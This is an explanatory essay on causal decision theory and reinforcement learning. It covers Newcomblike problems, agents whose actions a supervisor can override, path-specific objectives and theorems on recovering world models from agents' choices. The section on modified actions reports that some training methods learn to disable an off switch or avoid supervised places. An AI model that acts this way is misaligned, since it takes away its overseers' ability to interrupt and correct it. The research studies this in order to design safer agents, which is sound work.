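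The graph determines what an agent can learn from its experience. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. If its graph has an arrow from its action to the contents of box B, it can learn that box B is usually full when it takes one box. Without that arrow, it will estimate a single probability that box B is full and take both boxes. More rounds would improve the estimate but wouldn't add the arrow.

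An agent that considers every computable environment doesn't need to be given a graph, but it can still reach a strange conclusion about what it controls. Suppose several copies of AIXI are each connected to one robot arm. They run the same program and receive the same observations, so the arms always move together, and each copy will learn that it controls all of them. A copy would need extra data to represent the arms as moving independently.

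This belief never leads to a wrong prediction as long as the copies stay synchronized. An engineer might still call it false, because disconnecting one copy would stop only one arm.

Random exploration could provide the extra data, depending on where the randomness comes from. Suppose two copies of a simple learning program play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and sometimes choose at random. If both use the same sequence of random numbers, their choices always match, so each copy gets $1,000,000 whenever it cooperates and $1,000 whenever it defects. If they use different sequences, then when one copy explores, the other is usually following its normal policy. The exploring copy finds that defecting pays $1,000 more, whatever the other copy is doing. So the same program could learn the comparison that favours cooperation or the one that favours defection.

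### Planning with a model that includes the agent

AIXI can't represent itself as one of several copies because its model treats the agent as separate from the environment. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study an agent that is part of its environment. Its model contains a hidden state s, which can affect both its actions a and its later percepts e. For example, looking at cat pictures might be a way to procrastinate but also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

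For a single decision, EDT and CDT differ only in the probability they assign to the hidden state:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

There are two ways to extend EDT to an agent that makes several decisions in a row. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent treats everything it plans to do as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

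Everitt, Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't pay, it may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Petting the kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so neither evidential agent would do it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents have the parasite and that half of those who skip the doctor meet a kitten. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. Then 60% of infected agents and 90% of the others behave consistently with the policy "pet no kittens", since agents who never meet a kitten can't break it. A policy-evidential agent that plans to follow this policy therefore lowers its probability of having the parasite from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40% before it meets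 a kitten. An action-evidential agent stays at 50% until it meets one.

In Everitt, Leike and Hutter's version, the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor and the action-evidential agent goes. A CDT agent also goes, and it pets the kitten.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter require a policy-evidential agent's plans to be ones it would actually carry out. This rules out making rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained, because that action usually wouldn't be the best one if it did rain.

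Causal decision theory (CDT) provably has only one version. Intervening on a later action gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state, and a later action can't affect what the agent perceives before it. A CDT agent therefore makes the same prediction about its next observation whether it intervenes on its next action or on its whole future policy.

A CDT agent can still prepare for later decisions, for example by binding itself to one-boxing before the prediction. In an example from Everitt, Leike and Hutter, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Under the contract, taking both boxes is worse by $1,000, so a CDT agent would take one. If it can sign before the prediction and the predictor is 99% accurate, signing is worth $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 for not signing. An evidential agent never needs the contract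 because it expects to take one box anyway.

A modeller can also specify the hidden state wrongly. The contents of box B could be modelled as a hidden state that already exists when the agent chooses, or as a chance event when it opens the box. Both models can assign the same probabilities to every sequence of actions and observations. An evidential agent behaves the same way with either model, but a CDT agent takes both boxes with the first and one box with the second. Everitt, Leike and Hutter say that the modeller has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that a general principle for doing so is an open question. An agent that learns only from its own actions and observations can't work out what belongs there either, because both models fit its records equally well.

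### When the environment responds to the policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter assume that the agent already has an adequate model. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when an agent has to learn from rewards that depend on its policy as well as its actions.

They give the example of a manufacturer running a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so the trial might show that careful driving is better. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers may learn that they can cut these cars off. The trial would then overestimate how well a policy of careful driving works.

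Bell and colleagues study value-based agents. These agents estimate the future reward from each action in each state and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs, and box B is full with probability p, where p is the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. A full box is worth 10, and the other box adds 5:

Average reward from taking one box = 10p

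Average reward from taking both boxes = 10p + 5

For any given policy, taking both boxes always earns 5 more on average than taking one. But the policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to always take one box. An agent that takes one box 90% of the time will observe average rewards of 9 for one box and 14 for both. If it then takes both boxes more often, both averages fall, but the gap stays at 5. An agent whose estimates keep up with these changes will therefore move towards always taking both boxes and getting 5. Its estimates are accurate at every stage, but only for the policy it has at the time.

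More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based agent settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable, in Jeffrey's sense, if every action the policy selects is the best available given that the agent has that policy. The result requires that the agent's exploration falls toward zero and that its estimates become accurate if it settles. In this example, only two-boxing is ratifiable, as in the original Newcomb's problem.

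A weaker condition applies to an agent that stops exploring too early. Such an agent could settle on taking one box only because it never learned that taking both pays more.

A ratifiable policy can be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based agents learn to choose each move a third of the time, which is the best they can do. A game can also have several ratifiable policies. In one coordination game, two players with the same policy each get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, even though always choosing A would give each player twice as much.

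### When learning never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but an agent may be unable to settle on it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the probabilities in the agent's policy but not the result of each random choice. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

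An epsilon-greedy agent, which takes its highest-rated action except for occasional random exploration, can't follow that policy, because it nearly always rates one city above the other. If it rates Damascus higher, Death goes there and the agent eventually switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. Even if it spends half its days in each city in the long run, Death will nearly always find it.

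A softmax agent does better because it chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated rewards. A "temperature" controls how much the agent randomises, and the agent lowers it over time. Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling speeds, and the agents reliably learned this policy if they lowered the temperature slowly enough.

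Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. When a softmax agent gets close to this policy, its estimates push it away again, and they prove that it almost surely never settles. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win scores only 1. In five simulated runs of this game, epsilon-greedy agents kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer, but Bell and colleagues have no proof that this continues forever.

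Failing to settle isn't always bad, however. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent in their version of Newcomb's problem might usually take one box and estimate each action's value as the average of all past rewards from that action. When it first tries both boxes it gets about 15, so it switches. The predictor now expects it to take both, so it gets about 5 in each of the next two rounds. Its average for both boxes falls to (15 + 5 + 5)/3 ≈ 8.3, and it goes back to one box. Later trials of both boxes cause more of these lapses, but each one soon ends. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds, it will take both boxes in only about 2% of them.

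The same agent could do badly if it started by usually taking both boxes. Trying one box would then almost always give no reward, so the agent would have no reason to switch and would keep getting about 5 per round. Two agents with the same learning algorithm can get very different rewards depending on how they start.

Q-learning can reach EDT's answer or CDT's, depending partly on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's exploration, as in the trials at the start of this section. Bell and colleagues say that if the predictor predicts each action with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The agent's records would then show that taking one box, which is EDT's answer, pays more.

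An agent could avoid some of these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents learn to take one box this way, and methods that predict reward as a function of the policy, though they say it remains to be seen how practical these are. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up the same problem, describing an agent for simple bandit and Newcomb-like problems that plans using the lowest expected reward compatible with its beliefs. The aim is to do well in the worst case rather than to get the highest average reward.

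The source of the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. For example, suppose the overseer scores a choice in Newcomb's problem without opening box B. If she conditions on the action, taking one box gets the higher score, so even a CDT agent will take one box, because its action causes the score.

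### When something changes the action

A learning agent can also be wrong about whether it will carry out the actions it chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose actions can change before they take effect, perhaps because a supervisor intervenes or because the agent has damaged itself. They compare four training methods:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that get the most reward.
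- Q-learning values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next.
- Virtual Sarsa instead adds the value of the next action that the agent's policy chooses.
- Empirical Sarsa adds the value of the next action that actually takes place.

These methods lead to the same policy when nothing modifies the agent's actions. To see how they can differ, suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a goal, but a supervisor stops it half the time. It can disable its off switch first, at a cost of 1. In a separate task, the robot passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it is worth 1, but the robot will then be so unsteady that it reaches the goal only half the time. The methods would give these values, with the higher one in each task in bold:

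| Method | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | **10** | 9 | **11** | 10 |
| Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies | 5 | **9** | 6 | **10** |

The second row gives the true averages. Q-learning gets 10 for leaving the switch alone because it uses the value of the best next action, which is to continue to the goal. When the supervisor stops the robot, Q-learning records a reward of zero for stopping, but this doesn't reduce the value of continuing.

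Langlois and Everitt trained agents on two small grid worlds with these features, over 15 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa became less consistent late in the off-switch runs, which they attribute to unstable training. An experiment on imperfect oversight also agreed with their theory.

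Sarsa and Virtual Sarsa both learn about the policy they are currently following, while Q-learning doesn't. Yet Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, which counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that the algorithms' behavior depends on whether they learn about their current policy.

Langlois and Everitt explain the results by drawing an influence diagram for the problem each method in effect solves. In the true diagram, the supervisor's rule for overriding actions affects what the robot does, and therefore its reward. Evolution strategies optimise for this diagram. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa optimise for one where the robot always carries out the actions it chooses. In that diagram, the override rule affects reward only through the policy, so the robot has no incentive to respond to it.

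Empirical Sarsa is harder to represent because it takes account of future modifications but ignores any modification of the current action. Suppose the robot is in a corridor where the supervisor blocks half of its attempts to go forward. Going forward is worth 10 if it succeeds, and a side door that the supervisor never blocks is worth 8. Empirical Sarsa goes forward and gets 5 on average, whereas an evolution strategy would choose the side door. Empirical Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid places where a supervisor might intervene, but not to avoid actions that would trigger an intervention now. In some problems, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's equations.

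None of these agents needs an explicit causal graph. The graph that explains an agent's behaviour comes from its training method, and it can be wrong even if the agent has unlimited experience. Langlois and Everitt prove this for Q-learning agents that store a separate value for every state and action, provided that they experience every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocked an action would break that condition.

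A designer can use this to choose what the agent ignores. If the whisky agent recorded the action it chose instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning would treat the unsteadiness as part of the environment and learn to avoid drinking. The designer could still record the supervisor's interventions as changes to the action, so that Q-learning ignored them. This works only if the modification depends on the action the policy chooses in the current state, not on other features of the policy.

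Langlois and Everitt draw an information link from the override rule to the policy. Kenton and colleagues leave this link out of their version of the example because the agent chooses before it can see whether the human will override its choice. Q-learning breaks Kenton and colleagues' assumption that agents respond optimally to changed mechanisms. A Q-learning agent wouldn't respond to a change in the override rule, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that overriding has no effect on the agent's reward.

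Both 2021 studies mostly concern small agents that keep a table of values. Bell and colleagues list policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, among the methods to study next.

### Making the model wrong on purpose

Q-learning ignores the override rule as a side effect of how it works. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, deliberately train an agent as if some of its effects didn't exist. They are concerned with "delicate" variables, which are hard to specify a reward for and which an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs are an example, since we may not want a designer to decide which beliefs to reward.

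A path-specific objective works like this:

1. The designer chooses the delicate variable and a default action.
2. She works out what would happen to the variable after the default action.
3. She evaluates every other action as if the variable still took that value.
4. She trains the agent to choose the action with the best result.

In the post-choosing example, the delicate variable is whether the user is polarised. If the default is an apolitical post, the probability of polarisation stays at 0.2 for both actions. The values are then 0.58 for political posts and 0.68 for apolitical ones, as we found earlier with opinion held fixed, so the system switches to apolitical posts.

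Here the default doesn't affect the choice, because apolitical posts do better at any fixed level of polarisation. But suppose everyone clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.60, whether or not they are polarised. The probability of a click on a political post is 0.58 if the default is apolitical and 0.74 if it is political, so the choice now depends on the default. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible one. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a policy that the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, they suggest using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or holding it at its current value. The fixed click model that Everitt and colleagues proposed for the post-choosing system is an example of holding it fixed.

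The designer also has to calculate what would happen in a situation that can't occur, even in an experiment. Suppose a post affects how much time a user spends on the site, which affects both their opinions and their later clicks. To evaluate a political post, the designer has to estimate the clicks of a user who spends as much time on the site as they would after seeing that post, but whose opinions develop as if they had seen an apolitical post. Farquhar and colleagues say that effects over more than one time step generally can't be identified from experiments, so the method needs a simulator, further assumptions or an approximation.

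In a simple test of the method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets a reward of 1. The short path gets 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which evaluates its actions as if the person stayed on the path, goes the long way and gets 1.

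The false assumption affects only how this agent evaluates its actions, so the agent doesn't have a false belief about where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then saw that the short path was clear and took it. If a designer instead tried to make the post-choosing system believe that posts don't affect opinions, she would have to stop it from learning, because a few trials of political posts would show that they get 0.74 clicks, not 0.58.

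An agent can still change the variable as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the variable to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to cause harm. They admit that this is hard to prove for a real system.

Their second experiment violates this condition. It simulates a site with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default reduced the change in users' preferences. They did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations, and they added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

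## Whether capable agents contain a separable world model

A Q-learning agent can behave as if its situation had a particular causal graph while storing only a table of values. Other systems store an explicit model and have a separate planner that uses it to choose actions, so an engineer can swap in a better model without changing the planner.

In a system trained end to end, a single network turns inputs into outputs, and no part of it is designated as the world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes several things a network can learn to predict: the next action given the situation so far (a policy), the result of an action (a forward model), and the action behind an observed change (an inverse model). All of these follow from one joint distribution over actions and observations, so a network that learned that distribution would need no boundary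 between them. Zhu suggests that predicting text may train language models to make all of these predictions at once, since people write about actions and their consequences.

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. People often cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" against this view as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the theorem is weak evidence that a controller can predict anything, because even a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model under it. Researchers have recently proved two theorems intended to provide stronger evidence.

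### Reading a causal model off a sailor's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They use a causal influence diagram with one decision node and one utility node. An observer knows the utility function, the list of chance variables and which of them the agent sees, but not the arrows between the chance variables or their probabilities. The observer can tell the agent about a change to the environment and see what policy it adopts.

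The proof needs several assumptions:

- The decision affects utility directly, not by changing the environment. This covers classification and prediction but excludes most reinforcement learning.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- The agent copes with every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Forcing the variable to one value is an example, and so is reversing it.
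- The agent also copes with every lottery over such interventions.

Telling the agent about each change makes its task easier, so an agent that had to discover the changes itself would need at least the same knowledge.

The barometer example shows how the proof works. Suppose a sailor decides each day whether to go out. Sailing is worth 10 to her in calm weather and 0 in a storm, and staying in harbour is worth 4. We know these values, and that air pressure, a barometer dial and storms are involved, but we don't know how the three are connected.

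We tell her that with probability q someone will force the pressure low, and that otherwise someone will prevent a storm. We also cover the dial. If q is small she sails, and if it is large she stays. Let s be the chance of a storm when the pressure is low. Then

EU(sail) − EU(stay) = q × [10(1 − s) − 4] + (1 − q) × (10 − 4) = 6 − 10qs

She is indifferent when s = 0.6/q. If she changes her mind at q = 0.75, s must be 0.8. We can repeat this with other lotteries:

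| With probability q, someone forces | Otherwise, someone | She changes her mind at | Implied chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low pressure | prevents a storm | q = 0.75 | 0.8 |
| normal pressure | causes a storm | q = 0.44 | 0.1 |
| the dial to "low" | causes a storm | q = 0.58 | 0.31 |
| the dial to "normal" | causes a storm | q = 0.58 | 0.31 |

Forcing the dial either way does not change the chance of a storm, so the dial causes neither storms nor low pressure. The last figure also gives the chance of low pressure, p, because 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31 only if p = 0.3.

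To find out how the dial responds to pressure, we have to uncover it. This time, with probability q, someone forces the pressure low and causes a storm but leaves the dial alone. Otherwise, they set the dial to "low" and prevent a storm. If she sees a low reading, her choice depends on how often low pressure produces one. She changes her mind at q = 0.625, which implies that low pressure produces a low reading 90% of the time. If they force the pressure to normal instead, she changes her mind at q = 0.9375, which implies that normal pressure produces a low reading 10% of the time.

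We have recovered the whole barometer model, including the direction of its arrows, using only the sailor's answers about whether she would go out. Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all influence diagrams that meet their assumptions, and that it recovers every variable upstream of the utility node. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

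What we recover answers questions about interventions, but not counterfactual ones such as whether Ted would have stayed well without the asbestos.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. A sailor with only records of pressures, readings and storms couldn't tell which way the arrows ran without further assumptions. She therefore couldn't be sure of answering our questions correctly, however she learned from the records. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. This conflicts with the hope that a network with the right built-in biases could become robust without causal knowledge.

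### What happens when the sailor makes mistakes

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with some regret, which is the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best policy. If the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. Suppose the sailor's regret can be as high as 0.4. In the first lottery she could then change her mind anywhere between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, and we would put the chance of a storm between 0.75 and 0.86. With that much error, we could miss a weak causal link entirely.

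They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with the agent's regret.

Our mistakes about the agent's utilities distort what we infer about its world model as much as the agent's own mistakes do. If we thought that staying in harbour was worth 5 to the sailor, we would use s = 0.5/q and infer a 67% chance of a storm instead of 80%. Her choices would still look perfectly sensible under this wrong description. The theorem therefore helps only if we already know which node is the decision and what the agent is trying to achieve, which Kenton and colleagues' experiments are meant to find out.

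Richens and Everitt also list the size of the set of interventions as a limitation. They expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to still reveal part of the causal model. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment, since the assumption that decisions don't change it mostly serves to simplify the proofs.

### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do change their environment, and it varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each possible next state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

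A simple goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Agents can also receive sequences of these, and the depth n of a sequence is the number of sub-goals in it. For the most important goals in the proof, an agent succeeds if it completes any one of several sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

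The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and an agent that is optimal up to depth 51, this comes to √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 gives the same value if it can handle goals of depth 101.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If P = 0.01, an optimal agent at depth 51 reveals it only to within 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

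To see how the either-or goals work, we can return to the mouse on the ice, which ends up on the right 75% of the time when it chooses right. Let it walk back to the middle after each attempt. We then offer it two ways to succeed:

- Go right as a first move. Then, in 20 attempts to go right from the middle, end up on the right at most k times.
- Go left as a first move. Then, in 20 such attempts, end up on the right more than k times.

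The first move doesn't count as an attempt and only shows which alternative the mouse has picked. If k is 0, the mouse should go left, because it will almost certainly end up on the right at least once. If k is 20, it should go right, because it can't fail. The chance of ending up on the right at most 14 times is 38%, and at most 15 times is 59%, so an optimal mouse switches its first move from left to right at k = 15. We can therefore estimate P as 15/20 = 0.75 without watching any of the attempts.

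A mouse with a failure rate of 0.5 can pick the worse alternative as long as that alternative's chance is at least half that of the better one. The mouse could change its first move at any k from 14 to 16, so our estimate would be between 0.70 and 0.80.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the method fails for purely myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. If we ask such a mouse to be on the right at the next step, it goes right. This is the correct choice whether going right works 75% of the time and going left 25%, or 99% and 98%. If both actions have the same effect, any choice is optimal. An optimal myopic agent's policy is therefore compatible with any value of any single transition probability.

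They conclude that such a policy doesn't even partially determine the probabilities, which is a little too strong. The mouse's choice rules out some combinations, for example that going right works 10% of the time and going left 90%. Myopic behaviour can reveal which action is better, but not by how much.

The result also doesn't show that a myopic agent lacks a world model. A program could contain a perfect simulation of the ice and use it only to look one step ahead. Its choices would then reveal no more than those of a mouse that habitually goes right.

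### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then questioned each agent about goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. These are some of the average errors:

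| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked for agents that performed well on average, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

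However, all these agents were model-based, meaning that they learned explicit transition probabilities and used them to choose. The experiment therefore shows that the method can use an agent's choices alone to find a model that the researchers knew was there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

The agents' own models probably also explain why the errors stop falling. An agent with 500 steps of experience has a poor model, and asking deeper questions only recovers that model more precisely. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to those beliefs, rather than in reality. The procedure alone doesn't show whether the recovered model matches the world or only the agent's beliefs, so we need other evidence of the agent's competence before treating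 the model as a description of the world.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The original proof needs an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but Cifuentes allows the agent to randomise as long as its failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that tossed a fair coin between our two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

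The guarantee is also weaker. For an optimal agent, with P = 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the error bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Cifuentes finds this natural, because randomness often lets us solve a problem with less understanding of it. For instance, one fast randomised test for whether a number is prime uses much simpler mathematics than the best deterministic test.

The other extension covers agents that can't fully observe their environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded mouse with the same either-or goals needs knowledge only for its first move. After that it can wander at random, because it will eventually make its 20 attempts and the goals have no time limit.

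Cifuentes points out that this mouse could achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to its actual location, not to what it can perceive. If the goals referred only to its observations, a mouse in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the ice. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension is therefore weaker than it sounds for a robot with poor sensors, because its instructions would often have to be about things it could detect.

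A third change makes the original result more convincing by simplifying the goals an agent must understand. Written out in full, our either-or goal lists every possible order of successes and slips in 20 attempts, which is more than a million sequences. It seems odd to require an ordinary agent to understand goals like this. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise, again with a failure rate below 0.5, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

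For example, we could ask the mouse whether it would rather aim to end up on the right four times in a row or to slip on a single try. It should choose the four successes, which have a 32% chance, compared with 25% for the slip. If we ask for five in a row, the chance is only 24%, so it should choose the slip. These two answers place P between about 0.72 and 0.76.

### New goals and new environments

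The two theorems recover different kinds of model. An agent that can pursue new goals has to know how its actions change the state from one step to the next, but not how variables affect each other within a single step. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

In the barometer example, an agent could know exactly how the pressure and the dial will change together after each of its actions, and use this to achieve any goal involving them. It would not need to know whether the pressure moves the dial or the dial moves the pressure. The causal direction would matter only if someone else interfered with one of them. If the agent could push the needle itself, its transition probabilities would already include the effect.

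### Recoverable information and a separate module

Richens and colleagues infer that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for training agents without explicit models. The first claim holds if "model-free" means "without the information in a model". But engineers usually use the term for a training method. The theorem implies that if such a method produces a sufficiently general agent, the agent's policy will contain the information; it doesn't show that such methods fail. Building an explicit model could still be harder than training a policy that contains the same information implicitly.

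The theorems also leave open what form the information takes. An environment like the one in the experiment, with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible results of each action, has at most 500 transition probabilities. We could give an agent a table with its first move for each of our 20 either-or goals about each transition, which would take at most 10,000 entries. Another 400 entries would give the action to take in each state to reach each destination. If we filled in the table correctly, the agent would be optimal for every goal that the proof uses, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its first moves.

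Nothing in this table is a world model in the sense an engineer would want. Suppose the ice got worse, and going right worked only 50% of the time. In an agent with a separate model, the engineer could change one number and the planner would work out the new moves. In the table, she would have to change the mouse's first move for every k from 10 to 14, and perhaps some of the routes. If she missed one, the agent's choices would no longer fit any single probability.

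This table is practical only because there are so few goals. An agent that handled billions of different goals couldn't store every answer separately, and computing the answers from a common model would be an obvious way to save space. That is a good reason to expect something like a model in a very general agent, but the argument rests on memory and training, which are not part of either theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

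### Looking inside trained networks

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained networks, can provide more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt describe 2022 work by Li and others on a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data.

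This is much closer to the engineer's test of changing one number. The researchers changed the representation in one place, and the predictions that depended on it changed too, which wouldn't happen with a table of separate answers.

Richens and colleagues have two reservations about such evidence. First, researchers often find a representation by training a second program, called a probe, to read the state of the world from the network's activity, and it can be unclear whether the information was in the network, the probe, or partly in both. Second, they argue that inferring a world model from consistent responses to altered representations risks circularity, because an agent that responds consistently must already have a causal model.

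The worry about probes is reasonable, but the charge of circularity seems overstated. The Othello researchers didn't have to assume that the predictions would change in the right way. They tested this by making the alteration, and the network could have failed.

A better reason for caution is that a representation of the board is only part of a world model. It captures the current position but not what will happen after each move. Richens and colleagues make this distinction, and their method recovers the probabilities of what comes next. They also cite work by Bush and others on planning that emerges in reinforcement learning agents trained without an explicit model. If a network plans, it uses its predictions to choose, but neither extraction theorem can establish that a network does this.

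Behavioural and internal methods can also miss different things. An agent with a good model but a bad planner might fail at so many goals that its choices would reveal little about the model, while a probe could still find it. But extraction from behaviour works even when the network's internals are secret, and the same procedure applies to any agent.

### Using an extracted model

Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract world models from agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do, and use those models to check whether the agents' plans are safe. This would be valuable, but it requires a way to know that the agent is competent.

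Suppose a supervisor doesn't know how slippery the ice is. To check that the mouse succeeds at our either-or goals, she would have to watch it try, and in every trial she would see 20 attempts to go right. She could estimate P by counting the slips, without asking the mouse anything. The extraction method would save her work only if she had another reason to trust the mouse, such as its success at similar tasks elsewhere. Even then, she would have to assume that it was pursuing the goals she gave it.

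She would also learn very little about the agent's decision theory from an extracted model. In Richens and Everitt's diagrams, once the agent has seen its observations, its action provides no further evidence about the environment and doesn't change it. EDT and CDT agents with the same model would therefore answer every query identically. She couldn't use the goal-based theorem to distinguish them either, because the agent sees the whole state before it acts.

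The problems where the two theories disagree don't meet these conditions. If a predictor filled box B after examining the agent's policy, the chance of finding a million dollars in it would depend on that policy, so there would be no fixed transition probabilities to recover.
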